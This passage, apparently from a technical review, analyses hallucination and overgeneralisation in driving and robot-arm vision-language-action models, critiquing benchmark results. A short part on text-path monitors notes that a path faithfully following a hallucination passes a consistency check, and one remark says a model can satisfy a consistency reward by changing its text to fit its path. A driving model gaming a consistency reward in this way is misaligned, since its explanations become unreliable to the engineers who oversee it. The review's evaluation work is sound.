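In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) studied the effect of damaged images using Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which every pixel is labelled with one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. They damaged the photographs in three ways, each at three levels. Motion blur smeared the image sideways over 7, 15 or 25 pixels. Darkening lowered the brightness and added noise. Occlusion covered about 8%, 15% or 25% of the image with a randomly placed rectangle.

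Each damaged photograph then went to three segmentation models, which label every pixel, and separately to three vision-language models. The paper describes segmentation as an upstream step, but the vision-language models never received the segmentation output. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of model on the same damaged photographs and does not show errors passing from one to the other.

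Only one of the three vision-language models, Qwen2-VL, writes text. CLIP and SigLIP score how well a given name matches an image, so Cheng and Li took the highest-scoring object names as the model's "mentions". They then calculated three rates:

- The hallucination rate is the share of mentioned object classes that are absent from the scene.
- The critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical class that is present, such as pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs.
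- The safety misinterpretation rate is the share of images for which the answer to "Is it safe to proceed forward?" differs from a reference answer.

Suppose a scene contains a car, a pedestrian, a cyclist and a traffic sign, and the model mentions a car, a pedestrian, a sign and a bus. Its hallucination rate is 25% because one of the four objects it mentions, the bus, isn't there. The image also counts as a critical omission because the model left out the cyclist. An omission rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that the model missed 94% of pedestrians.

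| Image | Segmentation score (DeepLabV3+) | CLIP: invented | CLIP: omitted | CLIP: safety wrong | Qwen2-VL: invented | Qwen2-VL: omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77% | 17% | 94% | 58% | 12% | 72% |
| Mild darkening | 73% | 17% | 94% | 60% | 10% | 74% |
| Severe darkening | 26% | 22% | 94% | 78% | 15% | 70% |
| Mild blur | 73% | 19% | 98% | 52% | 12% | 68% |
| Severe blur | 43% | 23% | 96% | 36% | 17% | 86% |
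| Small occlusion | 66% | 11% | 80% | 46% | 8% | 74% |
| Large occlusion | 41% | 12% | 84% | 32% | 9% | 78% |

Cheng and Li's averages give little support to their conclusion that moderate drops in segmentation quality accompany severe failures in the language models. Mild darkening and blur lowered the segmentation score by 4 points and barely changed the other rates. Severe darkening had a larger effect on CLIP's safety answers, but it also cut the segmentation score from 77% to 26%, which is not a moderate drop. Most of the omissions were already present on clean images. The rate of invented content rose by at most 8 points in any condition, and under occlusion it fell for all three models.

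Nearly all the omission and safety rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with a sample of 50 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The method may partly explain the high omission rates for CLIP and SigLIP, since a short list of names cannot cover every critical class in a busy street.

The safety rates are even harder to interpret. Qwen2-VL was scored as wrong at least 98% of the time in every condition, mainly because it seldom gave a clear yes or no and the scoring counts non-committal answers as failures. CLIP's safety errors fell from 58% on clean images to 24% under medium blur. Blur removes detail from the images, so the errors probably fell because CLIP gave the usually correct answer more often.

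Cheng and Li also tested a GPT-family model on altered views of one street crossing. Even in the darkest version, the model reported the people crossing and answered that it was not safe to proceed. When a rectangle covered the centre of the view, it answered "uncertain" because the rectangle could hide hazards. Cheng and Li present this as unreliable. "No" would have been better, since the model also reported people crossing in the visible part, but "uncertain" is useful if the car's software responds by slowing down.

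### Why a pixel score can miss a pedestrian

The segmentation score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. It then averages this ratio over the 19 classes.

In an invented example, several people near the camera cover 60,000 pixels and a child further down the road covers 1,200. The model labels the nearby people perfectly and misses the child completely. Its score for the class "person" is 60,000/61,200, or 98%. If the other classes are unaffected, the mean over 19 classes drops by about 0.1 points. The drop depends on how many pixels the child covers, even if the child is the only person in the car's path.

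Scores for individual classes are more informative than the mean. If the paper's columns follow the standard Cityscapes order, severe darkening lowered DeepLabV3+'s score for road from 98% to 82%, for people from 78% to 38%, and for riders from 51% to 1%. But even the score for people is based on pixels, so a developer who wants to know whether the car would stop for a child has to count people instead, especially those near the planned path.

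### Inventing and omitting

If a model hallucinates a pedestrian, the car is likely to brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. If the model misses a real pedestrian, the car may not stop. With green lights, however, hallucinating one is more dangerous than missing one, which only makes the car wait.

Invention is hallucination by the working definition. Omission is harder to classify, because a description that leaves out a cyclist contains no false statement. The description becomes a hallucination if the model adds that the road is clear. If another program plans from the description and treats unlisted objects as absent, the omission causes context misalignment in that program. If dirt on the lens hid the cyclist, the vision-language model's own context was incomplete. Cheng and Li's omission rate combines all these cases.

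A driving model that invents fewer risks does not necessarily miss fewer real ones. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) trained a model to infer hazards from early signs, such as the brake lights of the car in front. In blind zones, on slippery roads and in poor visibility, the trained model invented fewer risks but also identified the real hazard less often.

A model can also make both mistakes at once. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, showed 25 video models 1,709 dashcam clips of crashes, near misses and other unusual events. GPT-5, which had the best score, reported something unusual or dangerous in 97.8% of clips but explained the event correctly in only 46.5%. Every clip contained an event, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100% on the first measure. When the prompt asked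 only for a description of the scene, GPT-5 mentioned the event in 31.2% of clips. The clips were not artificially damaged, so a model can omit an event even without a faulty camera.

Manalu and colleagues did not measure what a car would do with such answers. Guo and Song (2026) come closer in *Hidden Hazards* by testing three VLAs that output a driving path. They chose 691 recorded moments with a road user ahead in the car's path, and added glare or simulated dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. Both versions had the same amount of damage, so a difference in results shows the effect of hiding the hazard.

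On clean images, 16.1% of the plans by AutoVLA, one of the models, collided with the recorded position of a road user. Dirt over the hazard raised this to 20.9%. With dirt elsewhere the rate was 16.9%, a difference from clean images that could be due to chance. In scenes where only the plan made with the hazard hidden collided, that plan covered more distance than the clean plan 92% of the time, by 5.4 metres on average. Impromptu-VLA also drove slightly further when the hazard was hidden. The third model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down, and its collision rate on these scenes did not rise significantly. But in a larger set of recordings, hiding the hazard raised its collision rate by 1.7 percentage points by day and 9 at night, compared with the same damage elsewhere. At night it slowed only about half as much as by day.

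The hidden road user is a case of context misalignment, but a large smear over the lane is also visible evidence that something may be hidden. Of the three models, only Qwen-Drive produced plans that reflected this evidence. The test is open-loop, so the collisions are hypothetical. A real car would replan several times within the five seconds, but the dirt would still be on the lens each time.

### Recognising that the evidence is insufficient

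Nguyen and colleagues, whose paired questions the previous section introduced, tested whether models notice such gaps. For each question, they listed the evidence needed to answer it and checked whether the supplied images contained all of it. They then removed at least one required piece by withholding a camera view or a moment in time, without blurring or darkening any images.

For example, one question asks whether a pedestrian is moving. A sequence of images can show this, but a single image may not, even if the pedestrian is clearly visible, so the right response is to decline to answer. In about 60% of the incomplete versions, everything the question mentioned was still visible. A human reviewer checked 120 of the questions and agreed that the full version was sufficient in 117 cases and that the incomplete version was insufficient in 117.

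The main test had 2,830 questions. The last column gives the share of questions where a model both answered the full version correctly and declined to answer the incomplete one.

| Model, without extra training | Correct with full evidence | Declined with incomplete evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
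| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% |

Qwen3-VL answered 83.2% of motion questions correctly with full evidence, but when the evidence of motion was missing, it still answered 98.3% of them instead of declining. Gemma declined much more reliably when it had no images than when it had too few. It answered 55.3% of the incomplete motion questions, but declined more than 96% of all questions when the researchers removed every image.

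In a separate set of 161 questions, the models had to choose between proceeding, slowing and stopping. With incomplete evidence, the five models still chose an action in 97.5% to 100% of cases. The test counts this as a failure, but a model driving a moving car cannot avoid choosing an action, and slowing may be sensible when the view is incomplete. A fairer test would give credit for slowing and count only unsupported decisions to proceed as failures.

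After the models were trained on the pairs, the share of incomplete questions they answered anyway fell from 30.4% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL. Some of this improvement may come from a shortcut. If the incomplete version of a motion question usually has fewer images, a model can learn to decline by counting them. Counting would not help with a smear on the lens, which leaves the number of images unchanged. Replacing the missing images with irrelevant ones could rule out this shortcut.

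### Confidence on damaged images

A car could also slow down whenever the model's confidence is low, but this would work only if confidence falls when the image gets worse. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in five models with up to 10 billion parameters. They added glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion to the images in four sets of driving questions.

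Damage to the view changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on questions from French driving theory tests. Many of these questions depend partly on knowing the rules, so the stable accuracy is weak evidence that the models could still see. Damage had a larger effect on questions about objects, counts and directions in recorded scenes. Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it, and a rule that slowed the car at low confidence would hardly have reacted to the glare.

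Mammen and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that accounts for how much an answer depends on the image. They measured how often it ranked a correct answer as more certain than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On the driving theory questions, it did so between 48% and 58% of the time for every model and type of damage.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a stronger warning sign for Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning. When damage to the sensor data changed the written reasoning, the error in the planned path was 5.3 times as large. A car on the road has no undamaged copy of the image to compare against, so a monitor would need some other reference, such as the reasoning from a moment earlier.

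Mammen and colleagues tested a remedy that uses the model's own attention to highlight relevant parts of the image. It raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the driving theory questions by about 7 points, whether or not the images were damaged, but made the model's confidence less reliable. It also made the model less accurate on questions about distances and directions over time. Highlighting cannot restore an object that damage has removed from the image.

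### Ranking captions by what they share

In *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead compare captions from several models. They assume that accurate descriptions of a scene resemble one another, while invented details vary from caption to caption. The method needs only the captions, so it works with models whose internals are inaccessible.

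The models first write *n* captions of the same image. A sentence encoder turns each caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and these lists become the rows of a matrix *M*. Singular value decomposition breaks *M* down into patterns, and the method rebuilds the matrix from the fewest patterns that together account for at least 95% of it. The rebuilt matrix *R* represents what the captions share, and the remainder is *E* = *M* − *R*. Each caption's score is the length of its row in the remainder, *hᵢ* = ‖*Eᵢ*‖, and the method selects the caption with the lowest score.

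The test ran three small models on 300 images from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The researchers shrank the images and made the models' wording more random to provoke more hallucinations. Without ranking, 71–80% of captions were free of hallucination, depending on the model. Ranking ten captions from a single model raised the share to 73–81%. When the captions came from all three models, 87% of those selected were free of hallucination. Letting the models revise their captions in a debate gave 79–82% and took at least twice as long. The ranking method took 0.84 seconds per scene, enough time for a car at 12 metres per second to travel 10 metres.

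An invented example shows how the method works and where it fails. Suppose the encoder turns each caption into three numbers, one each for parked cars, a pedestrian and a third object. Each number is 1 if the caption mentions that object and 0 if it doesn't. There are ten captions, and all mention the cars and the pedestrian.

| Third object | Score of captions that mention it | Score of captions that do not | Selected caption |
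|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bus, in one caption | 0.89 | 0.10 | Correct |
| Invented bus, in nine captions | 0.06 | 0.78 | Includes the invented bus |
| Invented bus, in all ten captions | 0 | None | Includes the invented bus |
| Real cyclist, in one caption | 0.89 | 0.10 | Omits the cyclist |

The method removes a nonexistent bus when only one caption mentions it. When nine of the ten captions mention it, the only correct caption gets the worst score. When all ten do, every caption gets a perfect score of zero, so the scores don't reveal the error. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct for a nonexistent object that all the models describe.

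The last row may matter more on the road. The method cannot distinguish a real cyclist whom only one model detected from a bus that only one model hallucinated. The 87% figure does not reflect this problem because the test checked captions for false statements, not for missing road users. In the paper's example of a street scene, the caption with the lowest score mentions parked cars, a person near the curb and light traffic, but gives no colours or vehicle types, so it contains little that could be false. A safer design would use agreement to filter out harmless details but have the car slow down or look again if even one model's output includes someone in its path, though this would cause some needless braking.

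It is unclear how often different models make the same mistake on the road. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) provides a rough comparison from a different task, in which models had to click on the right item on a computer screen. Disagreement with a second, cheaper model revealed 61% of GPT-6.1's errors, whereas disagreement with a second call to GPT-6.1 revealed only 17%. This fits the larger gain that Long and colleagues obtained by mixing models, but the cheaper model still left more than a third of the errors undetected.

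Damage to a camera probably makes shared mistakes more common, because all the models receive the same damaged image. If dirt hides a cyclist from the camera, adding more models does not recover the missing information. Guo and Song tested a repair that fills the damaged area from the last clean frame, or replaces the whole image with that frame if the damage is extensive. When dirt covered the hazard, this repair lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%, while filling the gap from the surrounding pixels had no significant effect. But the clean frame in their test was at least two seconds old, so it could not show anyone who had stepped into the road since then.

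## Driving models whose stated reasons and manoeuvres differ

If a driving model describes a clear road while a pedestrian is crossing, the danger depends on how much the description affects steering and braking. This effect varies widely between driving VLAs, and a score for agreement between a model's text and its movement does not measure it, even when the score is high.

### From a sentence to a path

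*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a VLA in which a vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network, the decoder, then starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in a few steps into a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. At each step, the decoder uses the vision-language model's internal record of both the images and the explanation. The process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text.

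The explanation is therefore part of the decoder's context. If the explanation contains a hallucination, that context is partly false, but the decoder also has the images and may follow those instead. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes other models that derive the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Their explanations can sound right even though they play no part in the decision.

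The explanation and the path can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, and judged each by hand. An explanation was sound if it fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense. The table adds an example of each combination from the invented road-worker scene, where the light is green but a worker holds up a stop sign.

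| Explanation | Path | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Safe | "Stop for the worker", and the car stops | 91 |
| Sound | Unsafe | "Stop for the worker", but the car drives on | 9 |
| Unsound | Safe | "Stop for the red light", and the car stops | 42 |
| Unsound | Unsafe | "The worker is waving us on", and the car drives on | 8 |

Most of the 50 unsound explanations misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead, but 42 of the 50 came with a safe path. Unsafe paths were more common with unsound explanations (16%) than with sound ones (9%), though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not show that the text caused the unsafe paths, because misreading the image could cause both errors. To test whether the text is the cause, researchers have to change only the text.

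### Replacing the explanation

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in CARLA, a driving simulator. ORION answers questions about the scene before it plans.

The Uber team first measured how well each driving model's text fitted the scene and the action. Each test scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. Three language models labelled whether the text mentioned this feature, whether it invented anything, and whether it called for speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. The team counted the text and the action as aligned if the stated manoeuvre was compatible with the speed change the driving model commanded.

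ORION's alignment ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because it braked early and was already crawling while its stated plan was still to slow down. However, ORION's descriptions were less accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane, it invented objects in 50% to 72% of cases, compared with 17% to 21% for the two Alpamayo models.

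The researchers then replaced the model's text with their own and let the model plan from the same images. As a control, they put the model's original text through the same procedure, which changed the path only by tiny rounding differences.

Replacing ORION's text changed how it drove, but the changes did not follow the text's meaning. On an empty road, a text reporting a pedestrian blocking the lane raised its speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. Another text slowed it down, and slowed it just as much after the researchers shuffled the words. Answers consisting of the word "depicts" repeated 150 times slowed it to 3.5 metres per second. ORION's high alignment therefore seems to come from its text and path responding separately to the same images.

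Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, a false report that a stationary car was in the lane cut the distance it covered in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres. A false report can therefore cause a wrong manoeuvre by itself.

In a more dangerous version, the researchers placed a real obstacle on the road and told the model at every step that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The images apparently overrode the false text only when the obstacle was prominent enough.

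Four trials per condition can show that such crashes happen, but are too few to estimate how often. Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, so they probably interpreted CARLA's artificial scenes less well and relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper limit. They also repeated the hallucination throughout, whereas a real one might last only a moment.

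### The same question on real roads

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited explanations for 349 recorded drives, keeping to the format that the Alpamayo models expect. One kind of edit reversed the stated decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. To isolate the effect of meaning, they subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused.

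Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and by 2.1 metres at its end. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres on average, so the reversal had about a fifth of that effect. In AutoVLA, another of the models, deleting the text had more effect than reversing its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that explanations and actions are only weakly coupled, but their open-loop test measures the change in a single plan. In *VLADriveBench*, the false report of a stationary car also shortened a single plan by only 0.39 metres over two seconds. The 20-metre difference built up because the car kept replanning from a false text, so a weak effect on each plan can add up to a large effect over the drive.

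They also checked whether each path ended on the side named in the text. AutoVLA's paths did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. The Alpamayo figure may exaggerate the disagreement. Yu and colleagues describe a path that correctly nudges left within its lane but ends 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bends. A test based only on the endpoint's sideways position could count this as a contradiction. People who took the lane into account found that the path matched the text for 74 of the 100 sound explanations.

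Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the images and ran the models again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the removed objects, but the new paths did not always follow the manoeuvre they described. A model's explanation can therefore change correctly with the evidence when its path does not, so a two-run test for overgeneralisation has to compare the paths as well.

### Training the two to agree

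Nvidia trained Alpamayo-R1 to explain its driving by imitating explanations paired with 700,000 video segments. Each explanation named a driving decision and its causes, drawn only from what was visible before the decision. After this training, some of the model's explanations still didn't match its planned paths. In one example, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path it planned stopped halfway and never resumed.

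A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training shifts it towards those with the highest reward. The reward had three parts:

- For reasoning, a larger model compared the explanation with a reference and scored it from 0 to 5.
- For consistency, software converted the path into basic actions, such as gentle braking or steering left. The model earned one point if both speed and steering matched the text, and otherwise none.
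- For the path itself, the reward favoured closeness to the human driver's path and penalised collisions and jerky motion.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened as Nvidia added these rewards to a small version of the model.

| Training | Average distance from the human path | Reasoning score (0–5) | Text–path agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
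| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With safety reward as well | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the model's explanations improved but matched its path less often. The consistency reward corrected this and brought the path closer to the human driver's. Close encounters fell substantially only after Nvidia added the safety reward, so making the text and path agree does not necessarily make a car safer.

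The rise to 0.85 is also hard to interpret because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, Nvidia did not publish how it measured agreement. If it used the same matching rule as the reward, the figure shows mainly that the model learned to satisfy that rule. A model can do this by changing either the path or the text to fit the other.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that an explanation must agree with the model's path to reflect how the model decides, but that this agreement is not enough. They used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

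The replacement tests give more direct evidence of what changed. A false report of a pedestrian shortened a two-second plan by about 0.35 metres in Alpamayo 1.5, which had undergone reinforcement learning, and by 0.04 metres in the released R1 model, which had not. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The stronger link between text and action makes the text a better explanation of the action, but it also gives a hallucination more influence over the car.

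Nvidia also ran a closed-loop test of whether explanations help, comparing Alpamayo-R1 with a version that outputs only a path. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 17% of runs with the path-only version and 11% with Alpamayo-R1. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Driving from text answers

Some driving models have no path decoder and answer mainly in text. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them in closed loop by adding a second, general-purpose model as a translator. The driving model receives the images and outputs text such as "keep going straight". The translator takes this text, together with the images or a description of them, and outputs steering, throttle and brake values, which CARLA applies to the car.

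Each combination of driving model and translator completed between 3% and 13% of the 220 routes without a violation. DriveLM, one of the four driving models, completed 5% to 10%. A model from the same project had correctly answered nearly all the questions about other cars in the test by Xie and colleagues. The results do not distinguish collisions from other violations, so they do not give crash rates. Both translators are also small models that newer ones have long surpassed.

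Part of the problem is that a correct text answer can be too vague to control a vehicle. "Keep going straight" may be the right answer for every frame of a recording, but it does not specify a speed. When Zhang and colleagues let DriveLM include a speed in its answers, its success rate with one translator rose from 9.1% to 12.5%.

The translation also introduces errors. Dolphins, another driving model, completed 10% of routes with one translator and 2.7% with the other, though both translators chose from a fixed list of control settings. For DriveLM with one translator, the share of smooth driving was 65% when the translator used the list and 32% when it wrote its own numbers. An open-loop test that scores only the driving model's answers would not show these differences.

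The models also controlled two small robot vehicles on a model road. Each vehicle carried out a command for half a second, then took a new picture. On simple lane-following routes, the models' average completion rates ranged from 30% to 86%.

### Error rates and collision rates

The rate of errors in a model's answers therefore does not measure how often it would collide. In the sample from Yu and colleagues, a third of the explanations were unsound but only 11% of the paths were unsafe. Using unsound explanations to flag unsafe paths would have produced 42 false alarms and missed 9 of the 17 unsafe paths. Replanning may also correct an unsafe path before it causes a collision.

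The omitted cyclists and invented wet roads described in the previous two sections might therefore not have changed how a car drove, and good answers do not guarantee good driving. *CausalDriveBench* asked models to plan for an altered version of a scene, such as one where the light had turned red. Most models either overreacted or kept close to the path they had planned for the original scene. Correct text is also weak evidence that the model based its action on it, as ORION's response to "depicts" shows.

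### Using the text to find faults

Written reasoning can help engineers find faults even if it does not cause the action. If a sound explanation calls for a stop but the path continues, something has gone wrong. Among the 100 sound explanations in Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 paths that did not match their explanations were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did.

One monitor uses a language model to check whether a driving model's explanation, its path and the shape of the lane are consistent. With Claude Opus 5.5, it flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. Without the lane information, it flagged 5 unsafe paths and raised 28 false alarms. Conventional monitors that ignore the text, such as one based on the distance to other road users, flagged at most 4 unsafe paths.

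Nine unsafe paths are a small sample. People had also already removed the 50 unsound explanations, an advantage the monitor would not have on the road. Eight more unsafe paths came with those explanations, and a path that faithfully follows a hallucination would pass a consistency check.

*Lost in Fog* provides larger-scale support from almost 16,000 tests of Alpamayo R1 on damaged sensor data. Across eight kinds of damage, those that more often changed the explanation also caused larger changes in the path, with a correlation of 0.99. Explanations can also be used in training. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for explanations that fitted the scene and were logically consistent, and it responded 1.6 times as well to artificially created rare situations as a leading existing model.

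Nguyen and colleagues' simulations provide the clearest example of using a model's text to diagnose a failure. Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on an empty suburban road and did not finish any of its four trials. Its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, the car finished every time. A record of the car's motion would have shown only that it stopped, whereas the text suggested a cause the researchers could test. The same text from ORION would have been a poor guide, so engineers need to test each model by replacing its text before they rely on its explanations.

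## Robot arms that repeat the task they were trained on

A VLA for a robot arm typically outputs only movements, so testers look for overgeneralisation by changing the scene or the instruction and checking whether the arm still performs the task it was trained on. Tests since October 2025 have repeatedly found this behaviour in simulation, and one study also found it on a physical arm.

### Training and testing on the same scenes

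Developers usually start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet. They then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes. At each step the model receives camera images, the arm's current position and the instruction, and predicts the next short series of movements. To prepare the model for particular tasks, developers fine-tune it on demonstrations of those tasks until its movements closely match the recorded ones.

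The usual test is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Researchers mostly report results on four groups of ten tasks. In the object group, the arm puts groceries into a basket. In the goal group, all ten tasks share one scene. The spatial group varies the target's position, and tasks in the long group require several steps. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are shifted so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

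If a scene appears with only one task, a model can succeed by memorising which movement goes with the image. It needs to read the instruction only when several tasks share a scene. The driving models that answered from the wording alone took the opposite shortcut.

*When Vision Overrides Language* reports what happened when researchers deleted the instruction:

| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Object group, without | Goal group, without |
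|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |

In the goal group, an arm that always did the same one of the ten tasks would score 10%, and two of the models scored about that. A blank instruction is also unfamiliar input, which could explain some of π0's large drop. *LangForce* (2026) avoids that problem by training a model without instructions from the start. That model completed 44.6% of tasks on another simulated benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

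### Moving the object or changing the task

Zhou and colleagues altered LIBERO one element at a time and tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. The table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the four groups.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Instruction reworded | 97% | 91% | 96% |
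| Different surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

One task, putting salad dressing in a basket, was tested more closely. The arm followed nearly the same path when the dressing was swapped for alphabet soup, moved or removed, and when the instruction was replaced with nonsense. When the soup stood in the dressing's old place, the arm tried to pick up the soup.

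The bottom row of the table is less reliable than it looks. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A typical test program would therefore create context misalignment itself by giving the arm the old instruction and scoring it on the new goal, so an arm that followed its instruction perfectly would score zero. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores this affects. They cite a re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 received the new instruction and completed 26% of the changed tasks. That figure is probably fairer, but it is still far below 97%.

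The same fault would have kept the reworded instructions from reaching the models, but π0.5 still scored 96% on them in the re-evaluation. The fault may also make the nonsense test unreliable, so the deleted instructions in the previous table are better evidence. It does not affect the tests with moved objects, because their instructions stay the same.

Singh and Kanjilal measured how far an object can move before π0.5 fails. In the object group, its success rate fell from 100% to about 91% when the target moved 7 centimetres, to 60% at 14 centimetres and to 7% to 11% at 28 centimetres. It was zero at 35 centimetres, but half of those trials were impossible for any model, for instance because the object was out of reach. An arm that replayed a fixed recording would presumably fail sooner, so π0.5 evidently uses the image to correct for small shifts, though not large ones.

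### A cup that is no longer there

In an invented example, a robot arm has learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a red cup on the left of a table and put it on a plate.

When someone moves the cup 30 centimetres to the right, the arm still reaches for the cup's old position, closes its gripper and moves the empty gripper to the plate. When a bowl replaces the cup, the arm puts the bowl on the plate, although it was told to move the cup and should stop or report that there is no cup. The household planners that received instructions about missing objects were in a similar situation. When the cup is back in its old place with the bowl beside it, and the instruction is to put the bowl on the plate, the arm takes the cup.

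In each case, the model's context includes the change, through either the camera or the instruction, so the failure is overgeneralisation. If something blocked the camera's view of the moved cup, the cause would be context misalignment instead.

Only the empty grasp is easy to detect, because the gripper closes further than it would around a cup. In the other two cases, the arm grasps an object firmly and puts it in the right place, so the robot's sensors report success. A runtime check would have to identify the object in front of the gripper and compare it with the instruction before the gripper closes.

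### New camera views, starting positions and wording

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates for four of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's starting position | Object layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
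| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all groups together | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 4.0% | 41.1% | 63.9% | 67.0% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 30.2% | 39.4% | 44.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
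| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 76.5% | 80.1% |

The other three changes were to lighting, background and image noise. Changing the camera view or the arm's starting position lowered the success rate most, by about 60 points on average. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but that understates the camera changes, which can move it 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its usual distance. These failures may not be overgeneralisation, since a success rate does not show whether the arm repeated its old movement or missed.

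π0 still completed 70% of tasks under layout changes here but scored zero when Zhou and colleagues swapped objects. The layout column mixes displaced targets with added clutter, and π0 coped with the clutter much better than with the displacement.

Researchers found in 2024 that rewording an instruction could make language-controlled robots fail. Newer models seem to have improved, since rewording lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, less than any other change except a new background. But this average understates the effect on tasks where the arm needs the instruction, because rewording does no harm when the arm can tell the task from the scene. On the final version of the benchmark, which leaves out tasks that most models solved, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of reworded tasks in the object group and 53.2% in the goal group. For π0 the figures were 70.0% and 39.3%.

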